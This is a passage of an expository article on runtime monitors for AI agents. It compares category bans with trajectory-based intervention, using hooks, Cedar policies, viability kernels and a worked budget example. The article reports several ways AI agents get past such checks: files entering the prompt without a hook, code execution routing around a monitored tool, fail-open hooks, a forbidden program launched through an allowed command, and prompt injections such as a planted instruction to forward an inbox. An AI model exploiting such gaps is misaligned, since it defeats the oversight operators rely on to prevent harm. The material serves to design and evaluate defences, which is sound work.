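# When a runtime monitor should stop an AI agent: blocking categories of action or intervening on the trajectory

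## What a runtime monitor sees and what it can do

A runtime monitor is a program that checks what an AI agent does as it works and can intervene. Researchers have built such monitors for agents that write code, move objects around a house and drive cars. There are two broad approaches to when a monitor should intervene. It can forbid whole categories of action, such as deleting files or sending money, whatever the circumstances. Or it can intervene only when the agent is heading towards a state from which nobody can prevent the harm. Which approach is better depends partly on how the agent runs and what information reaches the monitor in time.

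### The agent loop

A language model only produces text, so developers make an agent by wrapping the model in a program that turns some of that text into action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this program in Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The program assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools for tasks such as running shell commands or searching the web. The model then outputs either a final answer or a request for a tool call, for instance to list the files in a folder. The program executes any requested call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model outputs a final answer.

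One user request can set off hundreds of tool calls in an order that isn't fixed beforehand. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) points out that the same agent may take different steps on two runs of the same task. A test before deployment therefore has no single behaviour to verify, so some checking has to happen during the run.

A natural place for a monitor in the loop is between the model's request for a tool call and the call's execution, when the action is still only text. According to Anthropic's reference for Claude Code, its coding agent, users can attach checks called "hooks" at this point. A hook that runs before a tool call receives the tool's name, its input (such as the full shell command or the file path) and some facts about the session, such as the working directory. A hook that runs after the call also receives the result. *AgentSpec*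 (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), which presents a small language for writing rules that agents' software then enforces, uses the same two points and adds a third, when the agent declares its task finished.

A monitor must check an action before execution to prevent it, because a later check can only detect it. Kaptein and colleagues note that an organisation can sometimes only check afterwards, for example when the agent runs on another company's servers and that company shares only the logs.

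A monitor also checks only what passes through it. In Claude Code, a file that the user mentions with an @ sign normally enters the prompt without a tool call, so no hook runs before the model reads it. An agent that can execute code could bypass a monitored email tool by writing a script that sends email directly. If a hook crashes, Claude Code continues as though there were no hook, unless the user has set it to block on failure. These engineering gaps are separate from the question of when to intervene, but they affect every rule for intervening.

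### States, trajectories and the two kinds of error

The *state* of a run, written $x$, is the set of facts about the agent and its environment that determine what can happen next. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run. To keep a system safe, control engineers start by dividing its possible states into two sets. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on proving that a system stays safe, defines the *constraint set* $K$ as the states in which the system must remain. All other states form the *unsafe set* $F$. The monitor's job is to keep the agent out of $F$.

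*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shopping agent that must never let its user's bank balance fall below the monthly cost of living. Here $F$ is the set of all balances below that threshold. Because $F$ is defined by the account balance rather than the words in the agent's output, a purchase with innocent wording can still lead into $F$.

A state can be inside $K$ and still be unsafe. A car travelling at full speed towards a wall one metre away is in $K$ because it has not hit anything yet, but no driver can keep it there. The viability kernel is the smaller set of states from which at least one course of action keeps the system in $K$ for ever.

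A monitor rarely sees the whole state. Pandya and colleagues stress that an agent never observes the true state perfectly. For example, a shopping agent may read the text of a web page, which might not show the balance. A hook that receives one tool name and one input is similarly limited, and has to look up the rest or keep its own record. Kaptein and colleagues suggest summarizing the history in a few running values, such as the most sensitive data the agent has read so far, whether a person has given approval, and the number of steps taken.

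Their notation also makes the difference between the two broad answers exact. They write a policy as a function

$$\pi(A, P, s^*, \Sigma) \to [0, 1],$$

where $A$ is the agent's identity, $P$ the steps it has completed, $s^*$ the action it proposes and $\Sigma$ a record that all the organisation's agents share. The output is the probability that the action breaks the policy. Ordinary access control uses only $A$ and the type of $s^*$: the function returns 0 if the type is on the agent's list and 1 if it is not. That is a *category rule*. A *trajectory rule* also uses the current state, the history or a forecast, so that it can pass an action at noon and refuse the same action at one o'clock.

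Either sort of rule can err in two ways. A *false positive*, or false alarm, is an intervention on a run or action that would have done no harm. A *false negative*, or miss, is a harmful run or action that the monitor lets through. False positives occurred in the tests of AgentSpec, where Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 30 risky instructions in each of 25 categories. In one category, unsafe deserialization (rebuilding program objects from stored bytes, which can run hidden code), the agent wrote 24 programs and the rules flagged all 24. The researchers read the programs, judged every one harmless and let them run.

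They could count those false alarms only because they read the code. When a monitor stops a run, nobody finds out how the run would have ended, so false alarms are harder to count than misses that end in visible damage. Any assessment of a monitor still has to include them because, as Kaptein and colleagues observe, a monitor that blocks every task achieves zero violations but allows no useful work.

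### What the monitor can do

Refusal is the intervention people think of first, but existing systems offer at least five.

- Refuse the action. The call does not run, the model receives the reason in place of a result, and the loop continues. The agent may then look for another route to the same end, possibly one that no rule covers.
- Ask a person. The run pauses until somebody approves or rejects the call. If Claude Code needs permission in a session that cannot show a prompt, and no hook decides the matter, it denies the call. Kaptein and colleagues doubt that asking works as a general answer, since a fleet of agents produces more requests than people can read with care.
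- Warn the agent. The monitor adds text to the prompt and leaves the next choice to the model. In one system the warning names the rule at risk, the current state and the evidence for the prediction.
- Substitute another action. A Claude Code hook can rewrite the input of a call before it runs. An AgentSpec rule for a self-driving car increases the following distance when the vehicle in front comes within ten metres.
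- Halt the run altogether.

The tutorial by Wang and colleagues describes a *safety filter*, which consists of a monitor that decides whether a proposed action preserves safety, a *fallback* that keeps the system safe, and a scheme for replacing rejected actions with the fallback. For software agents, a fallback can be anything that happens in place of a refused action, including stopping or asking a person. Fallbacks in this broader sense are not always safe. Pandya and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car approaching an obstacle at speed, where an AI that refuses to steer can cause the accident.

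A monitor's powers also limit which requirements it can enforce. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) cites two classical results. Schneider showed in 2000 that a monitor that can only stop a run enforces exactly the "safety properties", which are requirements whose violation happens at a definite point and cannot be repaired later, such as "never overdraw the account". In 2005 Ligatti and colleagues showed that a monitor that can also suppress and insert actions enforces all of these and others. For instance, it could require that a purchase and its entry in the books occur together or not at all, by holding the purchase until the entry arrives and then releasing both.

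### A stove, a parcel and four rules

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026), which presents a monitor that works from forecasts, describes a household agent whose user says, "Prepare dinner while I answer the phone." The agent turns on the stove to boil water. While the water heats, the agent is asked to fetch a parcel from the front porch and leaves the kitchen. The household's safety rule is that the agent must not be out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on.

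An agent that turns on the stove to cook dinner, then leaves to fetch a parcel the user wants, has done nothing that is or should be forbidden. For the first few minutes, nothing is wrong with the state either. But the longer the pot is unattended, the more likely it is to boil dry or start a fire. The time to act is before ten minutes have passed, while the agent can still walk back, switch the stove off remotely or call for help. The relevant state is whether the stove is on, where the agent is and how long it has been away, and a check on any single action misses at least one of these facts.

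In this case, the violation may occur while the agent is just standing on the porch. A monitor that runs only before tool calls would not run then. AgentSpec allows for this by letting a change of state trigger rules, as well as a proposed action.

The same pattern appears outside kitchens. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi, Shanto et al., 2026) describes two cases, neither involving an attacker. In the first, an agent that allocates capacity on a 5G network gradually lowers the priority of the emergency services' share. Each reallocation passes its local check, but together they make the network miss a mandatory recovery deadline. In the second, a clinical agent speeds up several hospital discharges. Each is justified, but together they break a rule about the overall observation period.

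Four rules for such cases have serious support:

1. Refuse by category: the monitor refuses every action of a named type whatever the state, so that the household agent may, for example, never switch on a stove.
2. Act at the last recoverable point: the monitor passes everything until one more step would leave the agent with no course of action that avoids $F$.
3. Slow the approach earlier: the monitor limits how fast the agent may use up its remaining margin, and tightens the limit as the margin shrinks, which is the idea behind control barrier functions.
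4. Act on a forecast probability: the monitor estimates how likely the run is to stay out of $F$ and steps in when that probability drops below a chosen threshold.

Each rule determines when to intervene but not how. For example, a monitor that acts on a forecast can halt the agent or only remind it about the stove.

### An example with numbers

The stove case is awkward to calculate with, because somebody would first have to say how fast a pot boils dry. Money is simpler. Suppose an agent buys computing time. Its state is a pair $x = (b, r)$, where $b$ is the budget left and $r$ is the spending per hour, both in whole units of money. Each hour the agent raises $r$ by 1, holds it, or cuts it by 1 (never below 0). Then it pays for the hour at the new rate. With $a = +1$, $0$ or $-1$ for the three actions, the next state $(b', r')$ is

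$$r' = \max(0,\, r + a), \qquad b' = b - r'.$$

The constraint set $K$ contains every state with $b \ge 0$, and the unsafe set $F$ contains every state with $b < 0$. From $(10, 4)$, a raise leads to $(5, 5)$, a hold to $(6, 4)$ and a cut to $(7, 3)$. Even the cut lowers the budget by 3 units, because the agent still pays for the machines it keeps running.

No money comes in and the arithmetic is deterministic, so the only unknown each hour is which action the agent will choose. The monitor receives $b$, $r$ and the proposed action before the hour begins. If it blocks a raise without substituting another action, $r$ stays unchanged, as it would under a hold. Halting the agent has the same effect, because the rented machines keep billing until they are switched off.

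Here is one run, from a budget of 20 and no spending:

| Hour | Action | Spending per hour, $r$ | Budget left, $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | – | 0 | 20 |
| 1 | raise | 1 | 19 |
| 2 | raise | 2 | 17 |
| 3 | raise | 3 | 14 |
| 4 | raise | 4 | 10 |
| 5 | raise | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | cut | 4 | 1 |
| 7 | cut | 3 | −2 |

The run stays in $K$ for six hours and enters $F$ in the seventh, while the agent is cutting its spending as fast as it can. A monitor that checked only for a negative budget would have reported nothing until the account was overdrawn. A monitor that checked for suspicious types of action would have found only the raise, which is the same type of action in hour 5, with 10 units left, as in hour 1, with 20.

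## The case for blocking whole categories of action

The simplest rule for the budget agent is to block every increase in spending. People who favour such rules accept that the rules will also block some harmless actions. In return, the operator gets a limit that holds whatever the model does and that nobody has to recalculate during the run.

### Why refuse by category

In *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, AWS argues that engineers must treat the language model as an untrusted actor and put the check outside it, at a single point between the agent and its tools. AWS is Amazon's cloud-computing business, and Bedrock AgentCore is its service for running agents. AWS distrusts the model because it can invent harmful actions with complete confidence. The model also can't reliably tell commands from data, so an attacker can plant instructions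 in an email or a web page that the agent will read (prompt injection). *Before the Tool Call* (2026) similarly describes the gap between what agents can do and what they should do as an authorization problem, like the one that early multi-user computers had before they gained access control.

*Least privilege* is an old principle in computer security that a program should get only the permissions its task requires. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) applies this principle to agents' tool calls. A simple program can check a tool call against a list because the call has a tool name and typed arguments, whereas the model's reasoning is free text.

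The categories can be narrow. "Refunds above $500" is a category just as "refunds" is, because the monitor can recognise it from the request alone, without the history of the run or a prediction of how it will continue. Identical requests get the same decision, and an auditor can read the list of blocked categories before the agent starts work.

The alternatives also have drawbacks. AWS expects people to tire of having to approve every action. A second language model can do the checking, but it takes time. *NOMOS* (2026), which presents a way to turn written policies into automatic checks, found that a model-based checker lengthened the average run by 74% and made 347 model calls across 250 airline simulations. A fixed rule took microseconds and made no model calls.

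An agent is also unlikely to persuade its way past a fixed rule, because the program that applies the rule doesn't take the agent's reasons as input. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) put a filter that uses no model between three coding agents and a mock web service. Agents attempted a forbidden request in 5 of 90 steps, and the filter blocked all five. Without the filter, such requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs. All five attempts came from the same agent, so the study is weak evidence of how often agents make them. It does illustrate that a filter can block a forbidden request even when an agent doesn't follow its instructions.

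### How the rules are written and enforced

AgentCore's policies use Cedar, a language AWS developed for permissions. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), the service became generally available on 3 March 2026, and security teams can change the rules without editing the agent's code.

1. An administrator specifies which tools the agent may call and under what conditions, either in Cedar or in ordinary English.
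2. If the description is in English, a language model translates it into Cedar. Other software checks that the result refers to real tools and parameters, then converts it into a mathematical formula and looks for logical errors. One such error is a condition that a customer be in the Gold and Platinum tiers at once, which no request can meet.
3. The administrator attaches the policies to a gateway, which carries the traffic between the agent and its tools.
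4. When the agent requests a list of tools, the gateway leaves out those that the policies would always refuse.
5. When the agent calls a tool, the gateway compares the request with the policies. It lets the call through only if at least one "permit" policy matches and no "forbid" policy does.

In Cedar, a ban on raising the spending rate in the budget example could look like this:

```
forbid (
  principal,
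  action == AgentCore::Action::"RaiseSpending",
  resource
);
```

The ban has no further conditions, so it applies to every user and every state. The gateway already blocks anything without a permit, but an explicit ban still holds if someone later adds an overly broad permit.

Cedar has no loops and keeps no state, which makes it easy for software to analyse. In one of AWS's examples, an administrator adds a condition to an exception in a discount policy. This narrows the exception, so the gateway would now discount an order for 73 limited-edition items that it used to refuse, even though the edit looks stricter. The analysis detects the change before any agent runs.

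An AgentSpec rule names an event that triggers it, conditions to check, and an action to take if the conditions are met. Wang and colleagues wrote a rule for a household robot that runs before the robot pours anything. If the target is not on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants, the robot must stop. This one rule prevented 96 of the 250 hazardous scenarios in their tests.

Progent adjusts its list of permitted actions to the task. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the agent may only search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack account, so the agent now needs permission to read mail and post to Slack. Later it reads a message containing a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If the agent tries to obey, Progent blocks the call because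 no rule permits sending email, and tells the agent to continue with the original task.

A language model writes these lists, and it could fall for the planted instruction as well. Progent therefore passes each proposed change to a solver, a program that settles logical questions by calculation. If $L$ is the set of calls that the current list permits and $L'$ the set under the new list, the change takes effect automatically only when

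$$L' \subseteq L.$$

Any change that would permit something new needs approval. At each step the agent has an ordinary list of permitted categories, but the list depends on what has happened in the run.

### What the rules prevented and what they cost

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on a robot facing ten kinds of household hazard. Without rules, the robot carried out 78.57% of the instructions that risked breaking or dropping something and 68.75% of those that risked damaging property. With rules, it carried out no hazardous instructions in any of the ten categories. It also completed fewer safe tasks, 54.26% instead of 58.62%, a drop of about one in thirteen. The checks took a few milliseconds in runs that averaged almost ten seconds.

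The researchers wrote those rules from descriptions of the hazards in the test, so the zeros show that rules can cover known hazards. On the coding tests, the rules flagged 333 programs, 58 of which the researchers judged harmless. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model flagged 87.26% of the risky code that o1 had not seen. They missed some of the rest because o1 had listed only the sensitive files that appeared in its examples, not similar ones. o1 also wrote a rule against dangerous pouring that banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant.

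Shi and colleagues tested Progent against prompt injection, with GPT-4o acting as the agent and also writing the lists. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on Agent Security Bench. The agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. These figures assume a careless user who approves every new permission. On AgentDojo, careful human review reduced successful attacks to zero, and only 6% of the changes to the lists needed approval.

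In the same experiment, narrow categories worked better than broad ones. A rival defence selected the necessary tools at the start and removed all others, without checking the arguments in each tool call. Because it had to permit or remove each tool as a whole, the agent completed fewer legitimate tasks than with Progent, and the defence stopped fewer attacks.

In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when users switch on coding agents' built-in restrictions. They ran six agents on the same model, GLM-5.2, and planted malicious material in the files and services the agents had to use. They counted how many of the attacker's aims and how many of the user's requirements each run fulfilled.

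| Restriction | Attacker's aims fulfilled, off → on | User's requirements fulfilled, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Block listed commands | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
| Allow only listed commands | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| No network access | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |

Each restriction was tested on its own tasks, so the rows can't be used to rank the restrictions. They do show that a ban interferes with the user's work when the user and the attacker need the same capability. Without a network, the agents failed 162 more of the checks on the user's requirements, and 161 of those checks involved something that needed the network. Their work on local code was almost unaffected.

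Blocking listed commands helped the user, because in some runs without the block, the planted material led the agent to copy a signing key into its report, which spoiled the report. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) also found that checks before an action can raise task success by preventing mistakes that would corrupt the data beyond recovery. A ban can therefore help or hinder useful work.

If a deterministic rule is wrong, it makes the same mistake every time. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which presents another rule system, cautions that determinism is not the same as correctness. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* includes an example policy meant to let one user, John, process refunds of "$500 or less", but the policy permits only amounts below 500, so the gateway would refuse John a refund of exactly $500. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026)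 notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make errors when they write policies by hand.

### When a ban is sufficient

Suppose a rule writer makes no mistakes. Whether a ban keeps the agent out of the unsafe set $F$ then depends on the actions it leaves available. Let $U$ be the set of all the agent's actions, $D$ the set of banned ones, and $f(x, a)$ the state that follows when the agent takes action $a$ in state $x$. The ban is sufficient if

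$$f(x, a) \in K \quad \text{for every } x \in K \text{ and every } a \in U \setminus D.$$

In words, from every state in the constraint set $K$, every action still allowed keeps the run in $K$. A run that starts in $K$ is therefore still in $K$ after one action and, by the same reasoning, after every later one. (Control engineers would call $K$ an invariant set under the allowed actions.) If even one state in $K$ is an exception, an agent in that state can enter $F$ without breaking the rule.

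A monitor that enforces bans needs no model of the future while the agent runs, but someone must know beforehand what each allowed action can do in one step from every state in $K$.

Blocking a category of action is easy when one identifiable action does the harm. Suppose an agent can read a company's customer records, add new ones and permanently delete old ones, and let $F$ be the states in which it has destroyed a record. If the monitor bans deletion, the agent cannot reach $F$, however long it runs or however clever it is, so forecasting its behavior would add nothing. Claude Code's auto mode similarly blocks some actions outright, though it otherwise lets a model judge what the agent does.

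The argument fails if the agent can also run arbitrary code, since code can delete records too. Zhu and colleagues saw this happen even when agents could run only listed commands. In one run, the monitor refused to let the agent start a forbidden program, and the agent then started it through a command on the list. Such detours help explain why half of the attacker's aims still succeeded in those tests. To apply the condition, a rule writer has to examine every general-purpose tool that remains, as well as the tool whose name suggests danger.

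Waiting is also an action, and no monitor can ban it. Blocking actions is therefore never enough once the agent is in a state where inaction leads to harm. For example, the household agent on the porch breaks its stove rule by doing nothing.

The budget example has this problem. Start from $(20, 5)$, with 20 units left and spending of 5 an hour, and ban every raise. The agent holds its spending at 5:

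| Hour | Action | Spending per hour, $r$ | Budget left, $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | – | 5 | 20 |
| 1 | hold | 5 | 15 |
| 2 | hold | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | hold | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | hold | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | hold | 5 | −5 |

The agent overdraws the account in the fifth hour without ever proposing a forbidden action. If it had cut its spending every hour, it would have paid 4, 3, 2 and 1 units and stopped with 10 left.

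No ban on types of action satisfies the condition for the whole of $K$. If the monitor also stopped the agent from holding its spending, so that it could only cut, that would save the run starting at $(20, 5)$. But $(1, 5)$ is also in $K$, and from there even a cut uses 4 units of the budget and leaves it at −3.

The ban on raising spending works from some starting points. If spending starts at zero, it stays there and the budget is always safe, but the agent can't buy any computing time. The ban on switching on a stove involves the same tradeoff. It keeps the household agent in the smaller set of states where the stove is off and inaction is harmless, but the agent can't cook dinner.

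The ban also blocks safe raises. For example, it blocks a raise at $(200, 1)$, which would lead to $(198, 2)$, even though the agent could then cut its spending to zero in two hours, spending 1 more unit and leaving 197.

### Combinations, and the reply

Some harms require several actions, each of which is fine on its own. *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a confidential document and then sends a message outside the company. Both actions may be part of its job. A rule writer who can only ban categories has to broaden the ban to include one of these actions, which also blocks every harmless use of it.

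The other option is to ban the combination, which requires many more rules. An agent with 30 tools has 870 ordered pairs of different tools, not counting longer sequences or the arguments of each call. The monitor must also remember what the agent did earlier, which Cedar can't do by itself because it keeps no state. Marín and Chaudhary (2026) object to engines of this type on these grounds in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*. They would still keep such an engine and add their own statistical monitor to it, but they have not yet tested that monitor in experiments.

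In *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026), an agent breached a consent policy by combining permitted actions in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that checked only intent made no measurable difference, but one that took combinations of actions into account eliminated the breaches.

Rule languages have begun to include history for this reason. Under *Sapien* (2026), a policy describes whole sequences of tool calls, and the monitor permits a call only if the run so far, including that call, could begin an allowed sequence. This is already a trajectory rule, but it doesn't involve a forecast. AgentSpec's developers have gone further. In the ProbGuard paper, they criticise AgentSpec's rules as reactive and dependent on hand-written domain knowledge.

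Remembering what happened earlier in a run still isn't always enough. *Local Allow, Global Deny* proves that some policies concern several runs, so two runs can each comply on their own but break the policy together. A monitor that follows one run at a time and never flags a compliant run detects none of these violations. Giving the confidential files to one agent and the email account to another may therefore not solve the problem.

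Defenders of category rules have two good replies. One is that the capability can be removed altogether. If an agent has no way to send anything outside the company, nobody needs to list the sequences of actions that end in sending. The network restriction in Zhu and colleagues' tests worked this way, and it hardly hindered work that didn't need the network. Removing a capability has little downside for an agent that never needs it.

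The other reply is to enforce a hard cap outside the agent. In the budget example, the company that rents out the machines could compare each hour's charge with the balance before the hour begins, and switch the machines off if the balance is too small. From $(20, 5)$ the budget would run 15, 10, 5, 0 and stay at 0. The agent could raise its spending as often as it liked without overdrawing the account, so there would be no need to ban raises. A cap on the total also catches a large transfer split into small ones, which a limit on each transfer would miss.

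A cap of this kind is no longer a category rule, because whether it blocks an action depends on the balance. It needs only two numbers, both of which the rental company already has, so it keeps most of the simplicity that made bans attractive. But it works only because the company can bring spending to zero at once. In the original example, spending falls by at most 1 unit an hour. If the monitor there waited until the balance was 0 with spending at 5, it could only cut spending to 4, and the account would be 4 units overdrawn an hour later.

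## The case for intervening at the last recoverable point

If an agent can cut its spending by only 1 unit an hour each hour, then from a rate of 5 units an hour it will spend at least another 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 units before it stops. The monitor therefore has to intervene while the agent still has at least 10 units left.

Under the second rule, the monitor intervenes only at the last recoverable point. People who favour this rule argue that intervening earlier is premature, because the agent could still turn back by itself, and that intervening later is useless.

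The rule also doesn't depend on the agent's goals. In their tutorial on safety filters, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out that a filter's guarantee holds whether a person, an ordinary program or a neural network is in control. The filter only checks where the proposed action leads, so an operator can change the model without verifying the filter again.

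### Invariance and viability

The mathematics goes back to a theorem that the Japanese mathematician Mitio Nagumo published in 1942. Suppose a system moves continuously and nobody steers it, so that its state $x$ alone fixes its velocity $f(x)$. Describe a set $S$ of states by a function $h$ that is positive inside $S$, zero on its boundary and negative outside. If $f$ and $h$ are reasonably smooth, a system that starts in $S$ stays there for ever exactly when

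$$\nabla h(x) \cdot f(x) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } x \text{ with } h(x) = 0.$$

The left-hand side is the rate at which $h$ changes as the system moves. *Navigation in Unknown Environments Using Safety Velocity Cones* (2020), a paper on steering robots, explains the condition geometrically: at each boundary point, the velocity must point into the set or along its edge. The direction of motion elsewhere doesn't matter, because a continuous path can't leave the set without crossing the boundary.

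When a driver or an agent is in control, the velocity $f(x, u)$ also depends on their choice $u$. If Nagumo's condition holds at every boundary point for every available $u$, then $S$ is *invariant*, and no choice can take the system out of it. If the condition holds at each boundary point for at least one $u$, then $S$ is *viable*, and the system can stay inside if the driver chooses correctly. A ban on categories of action requires invariance, since every action it leaves available must be safe, whereas a monitor that can override the agent requires only viability.

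Hobbs and colleagues use the example of a car heading straight for a wall. Let $s$ be its distance from the wall and $v$ its speed towards it. The driver chooses an acceleration $u$ between $-1$ (full braking) and $1$. The constraint set $K$ contains all states with $s \ge 0$. It is not viable, because a car that reaches $s = 0$ with any speed left will leave $K$ whatever the driver does. Stopping from speed $v$ takes a distance of $v^2/2$, so while the car is moving towards the wall, the states from which it can still stop are those with

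$$h = 2s - v^2 \ge 0.$$

This smaller set is viable. The rate of change of $h$ is $-2v(1+u)$, which is negative for every choice except $u = -1$, so on the boundary the driver's only safe option is to brake as hard as possible. Inside the boundary, any choice is safe for at least a moment. If full braking slows the car by 1 metre per second each second, a car 8 metres from the wall is on the boundary when its speed is 4 metres per second.

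The French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed a general theory of such sets from the 1970s onwards. The viability kernel, $\mathrm{Viab}(K)$, is the largest viable subset of $K$. Its companion, the *regulation map*, lists the actions that keep the system in the kernel. For a system that moves in steps, as the budget agent does, the map is

$$R(x) = \{\, a \in U : f(x, a) \in \mathrm{Viab}(K) \,\},$$

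where $U$ is the set of available actions and $f(x, a)$ the next state. A monitor that follows the second rule passes an action if it belongs to $R(x)$.

Because the budget agent moves in steps, it can jump over the boundary, whereas a car has to cross it to get out. At $(20, 5)$ the agent has 10 units more than it needs to stop, but a single raise would take it to $(14, 6)$, where it would need 15 units and have only 14. The monitor therefore has to check every step, not only those that start at the boundary.

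### Finding the kernel by deletion

For a system with finitely many states, a short procedure finds the kernel:

1. List all the states in $K$.
2. Delete every state from which no action leads to a state still on the list.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round deletes nothing.

In symbols, start with $K_0 = K$ and calculate

$$K_{n+1} = \{\, x \in K_n : f(x, a) \in K_n \text{ for some } a \in U \,\}$$

until $K_{n+1} = K_n$. The first round removes states from which every action leads straight into the unsafe set $F$. The second removes states from which every action leads into $F$ or into a state that the first round removed, and so on. Each state that survives to the end has an action leading to another survivor, so a safe course from it never runs out. The procedure must end, because a finite list allows only finitely many deletions.

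In this example, the budget agent has spending rates from 0 to 6 and budgets from 0 to 20, which gives 147 states. The table lists the smallest budget that survives each round.

| Spending per hour, $r$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Round 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Round 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Round 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 14 |
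| Round 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 15 |

The rounds delete 15, 10, 6, 3 and 1 states. A sixth deletes none, which leaves 112. The last row is the cost of cutting to zero as fast as possible, $(r-1) + (r-2) + \dots + 1$, so the kernel consists of the states with

$$b \ge \frac{r(r-1)}{2}.$$

Cutting the spending rate always leaves the agent with more money and a lower rate than holding or raising it would, so if a cut can't save the account, no other choice can.

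The state $(12, 6)$ breaks no rule, and the account still holds 12 units, but the kernel requires 15. If the agent cuts spending every hour from there, the budget runs 7, 3, 0, −2. The account goes into overdraft in hour 4, and the procedure deletes the state in round 4, because each round checks one hour further ahead.

The run that began with 20 units and no spending contains the same kind of state. In hour 5 the agent raised its spending and arrived at $(5, 5)$, where it needed 10 units to stop. After that, no monitor could have prevented the overdraft, which came two hours later. A monitor that checked actions against the kernel would have blocked the raise.

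The kernel depends on what the agent or monitor can do as well as on where the danger lies. If the rental company could switch off the machines immediately, as with the hard cap, the kernel would be all of $K$.

### The safety value function and its filter

The kernel divides states into recoverable and lost. Control engineers often calculate a number instead, which also tells them how much room is left. Let $\ell(x)$ measure the distance from state $x$ to the unsafe set, with negative values for states inside it. The *safety value function* is

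$$V(x) = \max_{\text{courses of action}} \; \min_{t \ge 0} \; \ell(x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the state after $t$ steps. For each possible course of action, one finds the closest that the run ever comes to failure, and then picks the course on which this closest approach is least close. The tutorial by Wang and colleagues describes this as maximizing the minimum distance to the failure set. The kernel contains exactly the states with $V(x) \ge 0$.

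Nobody has to try every course of action to calculate $V$. As *CrossSafe* (2026), a paper on safety filters for robots, sets out, the function satisfies

$$V(x) = \min\Big\{ \ell(x),\; \max_{a \in U} V(f(x, a)) \Big\}.$$

So a state's margin is the smaller of its present distance from failure and the best margin available from the next state on. A computer can calculate the margins by starting with $V = \ell$ and applying the right-hand side repeatedly until the values stop changing. This is the deletion procedure with numbers in place of a list.

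For the budget agent, let $\ell$ be the budget itself. The budget never rises, so its lowest value comes last, and

$$V(b, r) = b - \frac{r(r-1)}{2}.$$

This is the money the agent would have left if it began cutting now. It is 10 at $(20, 5)$ and −3 at $(12, 6)$.

A filter passes an action $a$ if $V(f(x, a)) \ge 0$ and replaces it otherwise. In the budget example, an action that leads to a rate of $r'$ passes only if

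$$b \ge r' + \frac{r'(r'-1)}{2} = \frac{r'(r'+1)}{2},$$

where the first term pays for the coming hour and the second for the slowdown after it. Each action also uses up a definite amount of margin. A cut costs nothing, a hold costs $r$ and a raise costs $2r + 1$. At a rate of 5, a hold therefore costs 5 and a raise 11. With a margin of 10, the agent can afford two holds but not one raise.

Suppose it asks for a raise every hour anyway, and the filter substitutes the closest safe action:

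| Hour | What the filter does | Spending per hour, $r$ | Budget left, $b$ | Margin, $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | – | 5 | 20 | 10 |
| 1 | refuses the raise, holds | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| 2 | refuses the raise, holds | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | cuts | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | cuts | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | cuts | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | cuts | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | cuts | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent spends its whole budget but never overdraws the account, as it could under the ban on raises.

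Engineers call this filter *least restrictive* because it blocks only the actions that every monitor with a safety guarantee must block. These are the actions that lead out of the kernel, after which no later choice can guarantee safety. If an action stays in the kernel, a safe continuation exists, so there is no need to block it yet. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) notes that the kernel contains every other set in which a controller can keep the system safe. At $(200, 1)$, where the ban blocks the first raise, this filter allows thirteen in a row and blocks the fourteenth.

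But the filter needs more power than a ban does. From hour 3 on, the monitor must be able to cut the spending itself, not just refuse the raise. If it could only block raises, it would have to rely on the agent to make the cuts, and the guarantee would no longer hold for every agent.

### One unit too few

That run has no margin for error from hour 2 onward. If the monitor has missed a charge of 1 unit, the true budget in hour 2 is 9 instead of 10, the filter makes the same decisions, and the account ends at −1. If the monitor instead responds an hour late, the agent holds its spending steady for one more hour and reaches $(5, 5)$. Even with a cut every hour after that, it finishes 5 units overdrawn.

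These failures result from the rule's design, which lets the agent use all the available margin. An agent that keeps pushing toward the limit will end up where the smallest mistake matters, and the calculation doesn't protect against errors it leaves out.

One remedy is to include the errors in the model. The *robust kernel* contains the states from which the agent can stay in $K$ even if the environment does the worst it can within stated limits. (Mathematicians also call this the discriminating kernel.) *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) writes the corresponding value function with a disturbance $d$ that works against the controller:

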